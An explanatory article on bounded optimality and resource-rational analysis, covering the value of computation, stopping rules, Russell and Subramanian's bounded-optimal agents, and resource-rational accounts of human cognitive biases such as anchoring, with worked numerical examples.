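# Bounded optimality, computational rationality and resource-rational analysis

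## The cost of thinking: type II rationality and metareasoning

Bounded optimality, computational rationality and resource-rational analysis are related theories of good decision-making for agents whose thinking takes time, memory and effort. They grew out of statistics and artificial intelligence in the second half of the twentieth century, and cognitive scientists later used them to explain how people reason. Older theories of rational choice describe what an agent with unlimited computing power would do, while these describe how a machine or brain can best use its limited resources.

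### Expected utility and the difficulty of computing it

The older standard is expected utility. A utility is a number that measures how much someone values an outcome. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, so a treatment with a 70% chance of an outcome worth 100 and a 30% chance of one worth 20 has an expected utility of 76. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences satisfy a short list of consistency axioms chooses as though maximizing expected utility. "Economic man" is an ideal chooser of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes him as a hypothetical agent who has complete information about the options, foresees their consequences perfectly and can solve the resulting optimization problem, which is usually complex.

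That last ability is often out of reach even for a machine that holds all the relevant facts. Programs commonly store uncertain knowledge in a belief network, a diagram in which each node is a variable, such as a disease or a symptom, and each arrow marks a direct dependence between two variables. To recommend a treatment, a program has to work out the probability of a disease from the symptoms. Eric Horvitz (1987) pointed out in *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints* that this calculation is NP-hard in networks where more than one path connects the same variables, which medical problems often require. An algorithm that solved every case of an NP-hard problem quickly would also solve a huge class of other difficult problems quickly, and nobody has found one. Known exact methods can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. A network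 of 37 two-valued variables has about 137 billion combinations of values, and each additional variable doubles that number. The NP-hardness result concerns the worst case, and many networks are much easier because good algorithms exploit their structure to avoid listing the combinations. But the result leaves little hope for a general method that is both exact and fast.

Herbert Simon, an economist and cognitive scientist, responded to such limits by giving up optimization. A person who "satisfices", in his term, sets a level that counts as good enough and takes the first option that reaches it. Horvitz objected that simple rules like this may yield far less utility than a more careful analysis could, which matters most when the stakes are high. The rule also doesn't specify how high to set the level, which presumably should depend on how much time and effort further search would take. Some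 later writers have therefore widened the meaning of "satisficing". In *Ties*, a chapter on knowledge and rational choice, Weatherson (2024) follows the economist Charles Manski in using the word for any way of choosing that is sensitive to the costs of choosing.

### Good's two types of rationality

The idea that deliberation uses resources is older than computing. Weatherson quotes a 1921 footnote about a boy picking berries, in which the economist Frank Knight writes that "the rational thing to do is to be irrational" when deliberation is more trouble than it is worth. Taken literally, this is close to a contradiction, because if stopping early is rational, it can't also be irrational.

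The statistician I. J. Good removed the contradiction by distinguishing two standards. Type I rationality is maximizing expected utility as if thinking cost nothing, while type II rationality also counts the cost of thinking. Knight's boy is irrational by the first standard but rational by the second. Horvitz traces the distinction to a paper Good published in 1952. *46656 Varieties of Bayesians* (Good, 1971), a letter to a statistics journal, defines type II rationality as the recommendation to "maximize expected utility allowing for the cost of theorizing".

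The letter is partly a joke, in which Good classifies Bayesians, people who assign probabilities to hypotheses and try to be consistent about it, by their answers to eleven questions. He multiplies the numbers of possible answers to get the number in the title. One question is how precise a person's probability judgments are. Good allows for a statistician who believes that these judgments are only rough comparisons, such as that one hypothesis is likelier than another, yet often writes down exact numbers because they are simpler to work with. He presents this as an application of type II rationality and puts himself in that category. A type I reasoner would have no excuse for the false precision. Good adds that judgments remain open to revision, so the most anyone can expect is consistency among mature judgments. A type II reasoner may therefore hold conflicting beliefs until finding the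 conflict is worth the trouble.

The gap between the standards appears even in supermarket shopping. In Weatherson's example, a shopper called David wants a can of chickpeas from a full shelf. The cans are almost identical, but one has a slightly faded label and another a tiny dent, and each such mark changes the chance that the food is bad by perhaps one in a million. One of the cans therefore almost certainly has the highest expected utility, but finding out which would take David more time and effort than the difference is worth. So a shopper who tries to maximize expected utility in every purchase will predictably end up with less of it than one who does not.

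### The value of a computation

Good's definition does not specify how to weigh the cost of thinking against its benefits. By 1968, Good had applied decision theory to the control of search in chess programs. In the 1980s, Horvitz and colleagues at Stanford turned this approach into a general method for computers reasoning under uncertainty and time pressure. The method is a form of metareasoning, or reasoning about which computations to run and when to stop.

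Horvitz splits the total worth of a computation, its "comprehensive value", into two parts. The object-related value is the expected utility of the best action available, given what the program has worked out so far. The inference-related cost is whatever the reasoning itself uses up or spoils. In the simplest case the second is subtracted from the first, and the value of computing for a further time t is

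value of computation = (expected object-related value after t) − (object-related value now) − (cost of t).

Thinking can have costs other than time. Horvitz includes the cost to a physician of not understanding why a program gives the advice it does. Weatherson adds that some ways of choosing may make people less happy with whatever they choose. He cites a 2002 study by Barry Schwartz and colleagues in which consumers who tried to find the best option were less satisfied than those who settled for a good one. The evidence for this effect is mixed. A later study that divided the two groups differently found no effect, and two meta-analyses disagree on the related claim that more choice makes people less happy.

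None of this helps much if a program produces nothing until it finishes. Horvitz noted that computer scientists had concentrated on how long an algorithm takes to finish, as though an unfinished computation were worthless, even though a half-sorted file can be quite useful to someone who needs it now. Horvitz therefore favoured flexible algorithms, which other researchers call anytime algorithms. A user can interrupt one at any moment and get a usable answer, which improves the longer the algorithm runs. Ideally, the answer improves smoothly, never gets worse, and eventually becomes exact. Such algorithms usually take longer to reach the exact answer than methods designed only to produce that answer, because producing useful partial results takes extra work.

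The stopping rule follows from the definition. Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, state that an agent should stop computing and act when no amount of further computing has positive expected value.

Suppose an answer is worth 100(1 − e^(−t/10)) after t seconds of computing. Its value is 63 after ten seconds and 86 after twenty, and it approaches 100. Suppose also that each second of delay carries a penalty of 2. Computing adds value at a rate of 10e^(−t/10) per second, which falls steadily, and the best time to stop is when that rate has dropped to 2, at t = 10 ln 5, or about 16.1 seconds. The answer is then worth 80, the penalty is 32.2, and the net value is 47.8. Computing for a full minute would produce an almost perfect answer, worth 99.8, but the penalty would be 120. If the penalty is 4 per second, the best stopping time falls to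 about 9.2 seconds and the net value to 23.3. If it is 10 per second or more, computing is not worth starting.

The cost of delay can also change which method to use. Horvitz illustrated this with a program that advises on a patient in intensive care and has three methods: a thorough one that improves its answer steadily, a quick one that improves rapidly at first and slowly later, and a stored rule that is ready almost at once and never improves. As the patient's condition becomes more urgent, the best choice shifts from the thorough method to the quick one, and finally to the stored rule. Horvitz drew the curves by hand, without data, so the numbers used here are only illustrative. The thorough method is the one described above, the quick one gives answers worth 60(1 − e^(−t/3)), and the stored rule is worth 20 immediately. The table gives the net value of each at its best stopping time.

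| Cost of delay per second | Thorough method | Quick method | Stored rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47.8 (stop at 16.1 s) | 40.2 (stop at 6.9 s) | 20 |
| 4 | 23.3 (stop at 9.2 s) | 28.7 (stop at 4.8 s) | 20 |
| 8 | 2.1 (stop at 2.2 s) | 14.0 (stop at 2.7 s) | 20 |

Each method is best in one row, so a crude rule of thumb can be the right choice even for an agent that has much better methods available. Horvitz remarked that tight resource limits can turn strict formalists into admirers of heuristics.

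In his own example, Horvitz multiplies the value of the answer by a factor that shrinks from one towards zero as time passes, reasoning that a correct diagnosis is worth less to a patient who has deteriorated in the meantime. If the factor is e^(−t/20), the thorough method should stop at about 11 seconds, with a net value of 38.5. Multiplying by a factor can never make the net value negative, so some computing is always worthwhile unless a stored rule gives a better result, whereas subtracting a penalty for delay can mean that computing isn't worth starting. Which form is right depends on the situation, and someone has to find out. In Horvitz's project, this meant asking expert physicians how much delay matters.

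### A decision about a ventilator

The 1989 paper by Horvitz and colleagues applies the stopping rule to a single medical decision. A 75-year-old woman in intensive care suddenly has trouble breathing, and the decision is whether to put her on a mechanical ventilator. She may be in mild distress or in respiratory failure. A patient ventilated unnecessarily may take a long time to come off the ventilator, with a long hospital stay and a high risk of fatal pneumonia. A patient in respiratory failure who is not ventilated may soon suffer a cardiac arrest.

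Let L be the loss from ventilating a patient who does not need it and G the gain from ventilating one who does. If p is the probability of respiratory failure, ventilating has an expected gain of pG − (1 − p)L, which is positive when p is greater than L/(L + G). If L is 20 and G is 60, for example, the threshold is 0.25. For this decision, the program only has to determine whether p is above or below the threshold.

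The program approaches p by computing an upper and a lower bound and tightening them. If it has no other information, Horvitz and colleagues let it treat every value between the bounds as equally likely, so an immediate decision should use the midpoint. Suppose the bounds are still 0 and 1. Acting on the midpoint, 0.5, means ventilating, with an expected gain of 20. If the program could finish its calculation instantly, the expected gain would be 22.5, because the doctors would not ventilate in the quarter of cases where p turned out to be below 0.25. Completing the calculation is therefore worth 2.5, before subtracting any loss from delay. When the bounds have narrowed to 0.1 and 0.6, it is worth 1.8. When they reach 0.3 and 0.55, it is worth nothing, because both bounds lie above the threshold and further calculation could not change the decision. The program should then stop, even though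 it still has only a rough estimate of p. Delay also reduces G, because ventilation helps less the longer a failing patient has waited, so the threshold rises as time passes.

Horvitz and colleagues tested the bounding method on several random networks and on ALARM, a belief network of 37 variables about the physiology of intensive-care patients. The method breaks one hard calculation into many easy ones, 144 in a typical case, and starts with those expected to affect the bounds most. Each took about 12 seconds on a computer of the time, so all 144 would have taken nearly half an hour. The gap between the bounds halved roughly every 36 seconds and was about 0.25 after 72 seconds. For the sample cases and utilities the team tried, the method could settle the decision well before completing the calculation.

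These results are preliminary, as the paper acknowledges. The team used ALARM as a testbed, updated it with one piece of evidence at a time, and relied on estimated utilities, and the paper reports no use with patients. It does show that a program can calculate the value of computation for a realistic problem, and that most of the benefit of a long calculation can come early. It also notes that working out the value of further computing can take up a significant amount of the time it is supposed to save.

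### The regress objection

The economist John Conlisk set out the general form of this difficulty in a 1996 survey, which Weatherson discusses at length. Adding the cost of deliberating about a decision problem P creates a new problem, F(P). F(P) also takes effort to solve, usually more than P did. Adding that effort gives F(F(P)), and so on without end. If a rational agent must optimize with all costs included, it seems that it can never begin.

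Critics have drawn opposite conclusions from this regress. According to Weatherson, writers before Conlisk's survey mostly used it as a reason to ignore the costs of deliberation, while later writers have mostly accepted that the costs are real and used the regress as a reason to abandon optimization and study experimentally how people cope. Conlisk himself suggested that the higher problems become so convoluted that one can safely ignore them. Weatherson finds this weak, because a convoluted problem can still have serious consequences, and because F(F(P)) may be harder to solve than P, so stopping the series there looks arbitrary.

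In practice, engineers stop the regress early. Horvitz conceded in 1987 that designers would often have to impose limits on metareasoning, either found by trial or assumed. One way is to settle the policy in advance. The 1989 paper proposes using idle time to measure how fast an algorithm converges on simulated cases, and storing the results for later use. The earlier example suggests how well this can work. If a machine meets delay costs of 2 and 4 a second equally often, the thorough method with perfect timing would earn 35.6 on average, not counting the time spent on metareasoning. Always computing for 12 seconds would earn 33.9. Perfect timing therefore gains only 1.7, and a second of delay costs 3 on average, so working out the best stopping time on the spot is worthwhile only if it takes less than about 0.6 seconds.

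Another shortcut is to estimate the value of the next small step of computing and ignore everything after it. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald used such short-sighted estimates in their work on game-playing programs in the late 1980s. The estimates take little computation, but they can stop a program too soon. Suppose the ventilator decision has a threshold of 0.25 and bounds at 0.15 and 0.65. The midpoint is 0.4, so the program would recommend ventilation. After one more halving of the gap, the midpoint must lie between 0.275 and 0.525. That whole range is above the threshold, so the next step cannot change the decision, and a program that looks only one step ahead stops. A second halving could bring the midpoint down to about 0.21 and reverse the recommendation.

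Horvitz and John Breese tried a third approach in a 1990 technical report. Horvitz's overview *Bounded optimality* describes it as an analysis of the ideal division of time between metareasoning and work on the problem itself. This approach accounts for the time spent on the first level of metareasoning. Finding the ideal division also takes time and computation, so the analysis helps most when someone can do it beforehand.

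All of these replies make the regress harmless only in particular cases and leave the objection of principle standing. Weatherson's answer is meant to meet that objection. On this view, following the procedure that is in fact the best solution to F(P) makes an agent rational. The agent does not have to work out that the procedure is best, or follow it for that reason. It needs only the right dispositions, so it has no second problem to solve. Any theory has to allow something similar at some point, since an agent that needed a further rule to apply each rule could never apply one.

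Weatherson argues that the series should stop at F(P) and not at P by adapting Conlisk's joke about economists on Mars. The Martians' models assume that everyone has all the facts and treat limits on computation as the only real constraint. When someone proposes to include ignorance of the facts as well, they object that an agent may also be ignorant about how best to act in ignorance, and so on without end. Human economists would not be persuaded, because they already accept expected utility as the right standard for an agent with limited information, even if the agent cannot say what its own probabilities and utilities are. Weatherson claims that limits on computation deserve the same treatment, so anyone who judges people by expected utility instead of by actual outcomes has no good reason to stop at P.

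The argument seems right about the standard of rationality, and it largely answers the regress as an objection in principle. It does not help an agent in the middle of a decision, who may have no idea which procedure is best. Someone or something else has to find the procedure. Weatherson credits Stuart Russell with a useful change of viewpoint, which is to ask how one would program a machine that must act in the world with known limitations. The designer can then search for a good procedure before the machine has to act.

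## Bounded optimality: the best program a machine can run

Russell and the computer scientist Devika Subramanian built a formal theory on this change of viewpoint in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). They judged an agent by its program, whereas earlier theorists had judged it by its actions or by how well it deliberated before each one. They chose the program because it produces both the actions and the deliberation, and because the designer controls it. An agent is bounded optimal if no other program its machine can run would do better, on average, in the situations the agent will meet.

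### Four standards of rationality

Tournament chess shows how this standard differs from three others. Each player has a clock and loses if their time runs out.

A perfectly rational agent meets Good's type I standard at every instant. It doesn't have to know everything, but it must take no time to choose, which no computer can do when playing chess.

A calculatively rational agent eventually arrives at the choice that was right when it started thinking. A program that searches every line of play to the end of the game is calculatively rational, but Russell and Subramanian say such a program may take 10^50 times too long. It would lose on time early in the game. In their view, much of AI had aimed at calculative rationality and then relied on shortcuts and trial and error to get usable programs.

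A metalevel rational agent finds the best combination of computations and action for each decision. In chess, it would examine exactly those lines of play that lead to the best move it can find in the time available. Russell and Subramanian equate this standard with Good's type II rationality, though they concede that Good may have meant something broader. The standard faces the regress objection because choosing which lines to examine also takes some of the available time.

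A bounded-optimal agent runs the program that would score the most points on average in tournament games on its particular machine. That program may rely on crude shortcuts and play badly in some positions, because only its average score matters. Metalevel rationality and bounded optimality coincide when a designer is preparing an agent for one decision in one situation, because the designer can build in the best deliberation. They differ when one program must handle many situations and use some of its computing time to work out how to think about each.

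The term "bounded optimality" is older than the 1995 paper. In 1987 Horvitz used it for a desirable property of reasoning systems, that of selecting the available strategy or sequence of strategies with the highest comprehensive value for a given problem and level of resources. That definition concerns how to reason about one problem, so it seems closer to metalevel rationality. Horvitz's later overview, *Bounded optimality*, describes a broader goal of designing an agent to do well over a sequence of challenges, such as those it meets in its lifetime, and traces that goal to the 1987 paper too. Russell and Subramanian, who credit Horvitz with the term, added an exact definition of the set of competing programs and proofs that particular agents run the best program in the set.

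### The definition

An agent function completely describes an agent's behaviour by giving its action after every possible history of percepts, which are the inputs from its sensors. The action may be to do nothing, for example because the agent is still thinking.

An architecture M is a fixed machine that runs a program one time step at a time. In each step it takes in the latest percept, carries out a limited number of instructions, updates the program's internal state and produces an action. L_M is the set of all programs that M can run. Each program l in L_M produces one agent function when it runs on M.

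An agent function is feasible on M if some program in L_M produces it. Feasibility is stricter than computability because the program must give the right output at the right moment, not just eventually. A computer could in principle work out the best chess move in any position, but no personal computer could do so before its time in the game ran out.

Let E be the set of environments that the agent may meet, with a probability for each. V(l, M, E) is the utility that program l earns when it runs on M, averaged over those environments by their probabilities. The bounded-optimal program is then

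l_opt = argmax over l in L_M of V(l, M, E),

where "argmax" means the program that makes V largest. The utility function belongs to the designer, and the program need not contain it or do anything that resembles reasoning.

Perfect rationality has the same formula, except that the maximum is over all agent functions, feasible or not. Restricting the choice to programs that the machine can run guarantees that some agent can meet the standard. Russell explained in *Defining Intelligence* (2017) that a finite machine can run only a finite number of programs, so at least one of them must do as well as any other. A personal computer with eight megabytes of memory has 2^(2^26) possible programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Only a small fraction of them play legal chess, but at least one must have the best expected tournament score, though Russell and Subramanian did not identify which.

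The best program can also change with the machine or the set of opponents. A program is therefore bounded optimal only relative to a particular machine and a particular probability distribution over environments.

Judging programs instead of actions can change what counts as rational behaviour. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Neyman about the Prisoners' Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If players with unlimited computing power play a known number of rounds, the only equilibrium is for both to defect every time. Neyman showed that if the players are instead finite automata, machines with a limited number of internal states, an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists when the number of states is less than exponential in the number of rounds.

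### Agents built from rules

Russell and Subramanian needed a small set of programs to compare in order to prove that one was the best possible. Their agents have decision rules, each with a quality q and a run time t. The quality is the expected utility of following the rule's recommendation at the start of the task. A program runs a sequence of these rules, and the agent acts on the best recommendation it has when it stops.

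In a made-up example, a quick rule has a quality of 0.4 and runs for 1 second, while a slow rule has a quality of 0.7 and runs for 5 seconds.

If the deadline is fixed and known, the best program is the single highest-quality rule that finishes in time. With 4 seconds available, that is the quick rule. On a machine twice as fast, the slow rule takes 2.5 seconds and becomes the best program.

If each second reduces the value of the result by a constant amount c, the best program is the single rule with the highest q − ct. Here that is the slow rule if c is below 0.075 and the quick rule if it is above. In both of these settings, running another rule first would only use up time.

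An uncertain deadline makes it useful to run rules in sequence. Suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10 seconds, and the agent receives a signal when it arrives. The quick rule has a 90% chance of finishing, so it is worth 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. The slow rule has a 50% chance, so it is worth 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. If the agent runs the quick rule and then the slow one, it has the quick rule's answer from 1 second and the slow rule's from 6 seconds. The sequence is worth 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.48, more than either rule alone.

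| Program | Deadline always at 4 s | Deadline always at 5.5 s | Deadline anywhere from 0 to 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick rule | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Slow rule | 0 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Quick, then slow | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.48 |

A sequence of rules isn't always better than a single rule. In the paper's own example, the rules have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and take 2, 5 and 7 seconds. With the same uncertain deadline, the best sequence and the 5-second rule alone are both worth 0.25.

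With many rules, there are too many sequences to check one by one. Forty rules can form more than a trillion sequences arranged in order of quality. Russell and Subramanian gave a method that builds the best long sequences from the best short ones, and proved that it finds an optimal sequence. For 40 rules that take from 1 to 40 seconds, it needs about 1.3 million steps, which is easy for a computer.

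They also considered a designer who has to learn the rules and their qualities from experience. If each learned rule is within 0.02 of the best rule with the same run time, and each estimate of quality is within 0.01 of the truth, the resulting program falls short of the best one by at most 0.04. The proof assumes that the designer already knows the run times and the probabilities of different deadlines. The paper also leaves out the case in which the agent gets no signal at the deadline and may miss it by continuing to think.

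Russell and Subramanian illustrated the possible gains with a simulated mail sorter, which had to read the postcode on each letter and send the letter to a bin before the next one arrived. They supplied 40 candidate neural networks with run times from 1 to 40 seconds, and assumed that a network running for t seconds reads a fraction 1 − e^(−0.9t) of postcodes correctly. The 1-second network therefore reads 59% correctly and the 5-second one 99%. Letters arrived at random intervals, and the machine rejected a letter if the network did not finish in time.

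The best sequence and the best single network both earned the most utility per second at about 6 letters a minute. At that rate, the sequence earned about 7% more than the single network, with no extra computing power. When letters arrived more slowly, the sequence did better because it rejected fewer of them, since a short network had usually produced some reading before a longer one finished. It also did better when letters arrived irregularly. The accuracy curve is an assumption, so the 7% is a poor guide to the gain in real sorting offices, but the example shows that arranging the same computations better can increase utility.

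### Asymptotic bounded optimality

Finding the very best program for one particular machine is a demanding goal, and the answer may change with small details of the hardware. Computer scientists face a similar difficulty with ordinary algorithms, and they usually ignore differences of a constant factor in speed. Russell and Subramanian defined a weaker standard in the same spirit. A program l is asymptotically bounded optimal if there is a constant k such that, for every other program l′ and every sufficiently high level of complexity n,

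V*(l, kM, n, E) ≥ V*(l′, M, n, E).

Here V* is the lowest value that a program earns in any environment of complexity n, and kM is the machine M made k times faster or given k times as much memory. They speed up the machine instead of giving the program more time because real deadlines are fixed. A program could satisfy the definition with k equal to a million and still be useless in practice, so they regard the standard as satisfactory only when k is not enormous.

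With this definition, they could construct a universal program that works under any kind of time pressure. It runs, in order, the best programs for fixed deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on. If each uses all its time, they finish after 1, 3, 7 and 15 seconds. An agent interrupted just before 15 seconds has completed the 4-second program but not the 8-second one, so its longest completed run is a little over a quarter of the time it has had. The fraction never falls below a quarter. On a machine four times as fast, the universal program's answer is therefore always at least as good as that of a program designed for the actual deadline and running on the original machine. If the component programs are themselves only asymptotically bounded optimal, the machine has to be faster still.

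In the two-rule example, the universal program would run the quick rule for the deadlines of 1, 2 and 4 seconds and the slow rule for the deadline of 8. On the original machine, it would get the slow rule's answer after 8 seconds instead of 6, and score 0.42 instead of 0.48. On a machine four times as fast, it would get the slow rule's answer after 2 seconds.

Without information about the deadline, no such schedule can guarantee a factor smaller than 4. In *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice*, Angelopoulos, Bienkowski and colleagues (2024) studied how much a prediction helps. A correct prediction of the exact deadline reduces the factor to 2, because the agent can time a run to finish at that moment. A correct probability distribution over deadlines reduces the average factor over that distribution to at most about 2.77. Both schedules still guarantee a factor of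 4 if the prediction is wrong. But when a schedule relies on one exact time, an interruption slightly earlier than predicted can raise the factor to almost 4.

The universal program also needs a stopping rule. It can stop at a signal when there is a deadline, but there is no such signal under a constant time cost. For that case, Russell and Subramanian borrow from Simon's satisficing and have the program stop once it reaches a set level of quality. They use the level that the best program for that time cost would reach, so someone has to work that out first.

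### Richer agents

Russell and Subramanian acknowledged that they had "exhibited only very simple agents", and they expected strict bounded optimality to be difficult to achieve among a larger range of programs. In their model, one task does not affect the next, and a rule's quality depends on its run time but not on how hard the particular case is. Learning happens outside the agent. An agent that learns for itself might have no stable best program, because it would have to keep rewriting itself as its program became obsolete. They proposed that AI as a whole could usefully be the study of bounded optimality, but added that this claim "may, or may not, stand the test of time".

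In 2017 Russell still defended bounded optimality as a way to make progress, starting with very restricted machines and environments. He also argued that the notion of a rational action makes no sense for a bounded system, and that one can only ask which configuration does best on average. This seems too strong, because one chess move can have a higher expected utility than another whether or not the player could have discovered it. It makes no sense, though, to require a limited player to find the better move every time.

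Some later proofs for richer agents come from neighbouring fields and do not use the term "bounded optimality". In *Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs*, Kutay, Eryilmaz and Shroff (2026) study partially observable environments (POMDPs), where an agent's sensors reveal only part of the situation. They prove a lower bound on how much utility any agent with B bits of memory loses compared with one that remembers everything.

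In one of their examples, an object moves at random around a circle, and the agent scores a point at each step for naming its position. Suppose there are 16 positions and the agent sees the starting one. After that, half the sensor's readings give the position and half give only the latest movement. Four bits of memory are enough to track the object perfectly. With three bits, the agent can store only the remainder when the position number is divided by 8. When the sensor gives only a movement, two positions are therefore possible, and the agent guesses correctly half the time. By the theorem of Kutay and colleagues, no three-bit agent can do better. If each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, the best possible score is 10 with four bits and 7.75 with three.

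This is essentially a bounded-optimality result, with memory limited instead of speed. The agent's computing time still carries no penalty, and the designer knows exactly how the environment works. For more general environments, the paper gives a method for building memory-limited agents and an upper bound on the utility they lose. These agents did better than those from other finite-memory methods on 11 test problems, but the proof doesn't establish that they are the best possible.

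### The designer's problem

Computing the best program may itself be intractable. Das (2006), in *On Agent-Based Modeling of Complex Systems*, calls bounded optimality the right goal but says it shifts the burden of rationality from the agent to the designer. But the designer has to solve the problem only once, whereas a metalevel rational agent would face a new one at every decision.

Later results confirm how hard it can be to find the best program. *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs* (2011) shows that finding the best action probabilities is NP-hard even for agents that ignore all observations, have no memory and choose each action with a fixed probability. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2019), in *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox*, analysed agents that choose among simple heuristics, each a short list of cues and actions.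 They proved that fitting such a set of heuristics to an environment is intractable for any adaptive process, including learning and evolution, even if the result only has to be adequate.

These proofs concern the general problem, and particular cases can be much easier, as the method for arranging 40 rules shows. Designers can also settle for a program that is probably close to the best. *Utilitarian Algorithm Configuration* (Graham, Leyton-Brown and Roughgarden, 2023) gives a procedure for choosing an algorithm's settings to maximize a user's utility, which falls as run time grows. Earlier procedures minimized average run time, but a few extremely long runs can dominate an average, so guaranteeing a good average takes a huge number of experiments. Using utility avoids this problem because utility has a fixed range.

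*Practical, Utilitarian Algorithm Configuration* (Graham, Rojas Velez and Leyton-Brown, 2025) describes a later version that performed about as well as a leading method without guarantees. They tested it on four real programs for solving logic problems, using 20 sets of problems. The method guarantees that, with high probability, the chosen settings are close to the best ones tried and few untried settings would be better. The guarantee covers only the settings of an existing program, and each search ran for 96 hours. Still, the method provides some of the same kind of guarantee for working software that Russell and Subramanian's theorems provide for simple agents.

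Das recommends using the best known program for the expected problems and testing it under realistic conditions. This doesn't prove that no better program exists. But the definition is still useful, because designers can still use V to compare two programs on the same machine without knowing which program is best overall.

Someone also has to specify the expected problems, and Das asks what happens if those expectations are completely wrong. In the two-rule example, the sequence is the best program when the deadline could fall anywhere between 0 and 10 seconds. If every deadline falls at 5.5 seconds, the sequence earns 0.4, while the slow rule alone would earn 0.7. A universal program partly protects against mistakes about time pressure, but not against mistakes about which opponents, letters or patients the agent will meet.

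One formal answer is to include every environment that a computer could simulate. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) describes AIXI, a theoretical agent that does this and gives more weight to environments with shorter descriptions. The weights depend on the choice of reference computer. The ideal version of AIXI also ignores how much computation it uses, though its inventor, Hutter, considered versions with limits on time and program length as well. Including so many environments also makes little use of what a designer knows about the agent's job.

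Das would instead judge an agent by the problems it would face in real use. If it has many jobs, they must share its memory and computing time. The best program overall may then do any one job worse than a program that uses the whole machine for that job, so a poor result on one task does not prove that the agent falls short of bounded optimality.

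## Resource-rational analysis: applying the idea to human minds

A brain is also a machine with limited speed and memory, so psychologists can ask what the best program for it would be and compare the answer with what people do. In *Computational rationality*, a review in *Science*, Gershman, Horvitz and Tenenbaum (2015) argued that artificial intelligence, psychology and neuroscience were converging on this approach. They use "computational rationality" for the view that intelligence approximates the decisions with the highest expected utility, taking into account the time and other resources that computation uses. Evolution or an engineer may build in a good approximation beforehand, or an agent may choose one through metareasoning when it faces a decision.

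### Errors from good approximations

Since the 1970s, psychologists have documented dozens of cognitive biases, which are ways human judgment systematically departs from logic, probability theory or expected utility theory. Gershman and colleagues propose that some of them are side effects of using limited resources well. A common way to approximate a difficult probability calculation is sampling, in which a program or person considers only some of the hypotheses, drawn at random so that likelier ones come up more often. The answer is close to correct when there are many samples, but has predictable errors when there are few.

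One of their examples is the sentence "The woman brought the sandwich from the kitchen tripped," which is grammatical and means that the woman to whom someone brought the sandwich tripped. Readers tend to take "brought" as the main verb and get stuck at the last word. A program that tracks only 20 possible interpretations can fail in the same way, because it may drop the correct one as unlikely before it reaches "tripped." In a simplified version, if the correct interpretation starts with a probability of 5%, a reader who samples 20 interpretations misses it 36% of the time, and a reader who samples three misses it 86% of the time.

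People also overestimate how often very stressful events, such as fatal accidents, occur. Someone who can imagine only a few outcomes does best to favour the ones that matter most, which then seem more frequent than they are. Habits may have a similar explanation. A moderately trained animal stops working for a food that experimenters have paired with illness, while an extensively trained one keeps working for it. Looking up a stored value takes much less computation than working out the consequences again, and after long training the stored value is usually accurate.

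These explanations show that a bias could result from good use of limited resources. To test whether one actually does, a researcher has to specify the resources and their costs and then derive predictions that could prove false. Gershman and colleagues concede that a unifying theory "remains mostly a promise for the future".

### The formula and the five steps

*Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) sets out a general method for applying this idea to human minds. It extends the psychologist John Anderson's rational analysis, which predicts behaviour by working out what would be optimal given people's goals and environment, with minimal assumptions about their mental limits. Lieder and Griffiths add the operations a mind can perform and the time and other resources each one uses. This lets them predict how people reach an answer as well as which answer they reach. It also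 narrows the search for explanations, since infinitely many mental processes could produce any given behaviour.

They start from bounded optimality, with the brain as the machine and a whole life as the task. Optimizing over a lifetime is impractical, so they divide life into separate decisions and charge each one for the time and attention it takes away from the others. The best heuristic for a decision is then

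h* = argmax over h in H_B of [expected u(result) − expected cost(t, ρ, λ)].

H_B is the set of heuristics that brain B can carry out, and u(result) is the utility of the judgment or decision a heuristic produces. A heuristic's cost depends on how long it takes (t), the mental resources it occupies (ρ) and what those resources would be worth in other uses (λ). The best heuristic has the highest expected utility after subtracting the expected cost of using it. This is close to Horvitz's comprehensive value, applied to a whole way of deciding.

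The method has five steps:

1. Describe the problem that a mental ability solves, and its ideal solution.
2. Propose a class of algorithms that the mind might use to approximate that solution, with the costs of running them and the benefits of greater accuracy.
3. Find the algorithm in the class that makes the best trade-off, using the formula.
4. Compare its predictions with what people do.
5. Revise the assumptions about the problem or the mind where the predictions fail, then repeat the process or stop.

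People in an experiment don't have to solve the formula that the researcher solves on paper or by computer. Lieder and Griffiths suppose that evolution, childhood development and learning have already found good heuristics for most decisions, so a person can use one without knowing why it works. This avoids the regress of deliberating about how to deliberate, but evolution and learning then have to solve the designer's problem, which Rich and colleagues proved intractable in general for at least one family of heuristics. Lieder and Griffiths accept that these processes have limits too, so they also define a weaker standard, which is the best heuristic given the limited information about the environment that experience and evolution have supplied. They don't expect people to meet even that standard perfectly.

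### Anchoring, step by step

Anchoring is the tendency of numerical estimates to stay close to a starting number. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number. They then said whether the number of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and estimated how many there were. Their estimates leaned towards the number on the wheel. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people start from such a number, the anchor, and adjust away from it too little.

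In a resource-rational analysis of how people estimate an unknown quantity, the ideal solution is the best estimate that the person's knowledge supports. The proposed algorithm starts with a guess and makes a series of small random changes, accepting or rejecting each according to how plausible the new value is. After enough changes, the initial guess no longer affects the estimate. But each change takes time, and later ones tend to improve the estimate less.

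Suppose someone's first guess is 10 minutes off and each adjustment removes a quarter of the remaining error. Each minute of error loses 10 points, and each adjustment takes time worth 6 points. The first adjustment saves 25 points and the fifth saves 7.9, but a sixth would save only 5.9, so it is best to stop after five, with 2.4 minutes of error left. If the time for an adjustment is worth only 3 points, it is best to make eight, which leaves an error of 1 minute. If the time is worth 6 points but a minute of error loses only 2, no adjustment is worth making. The analysis predicts that people adjust more when errors lose more points and less when their time is worth more.

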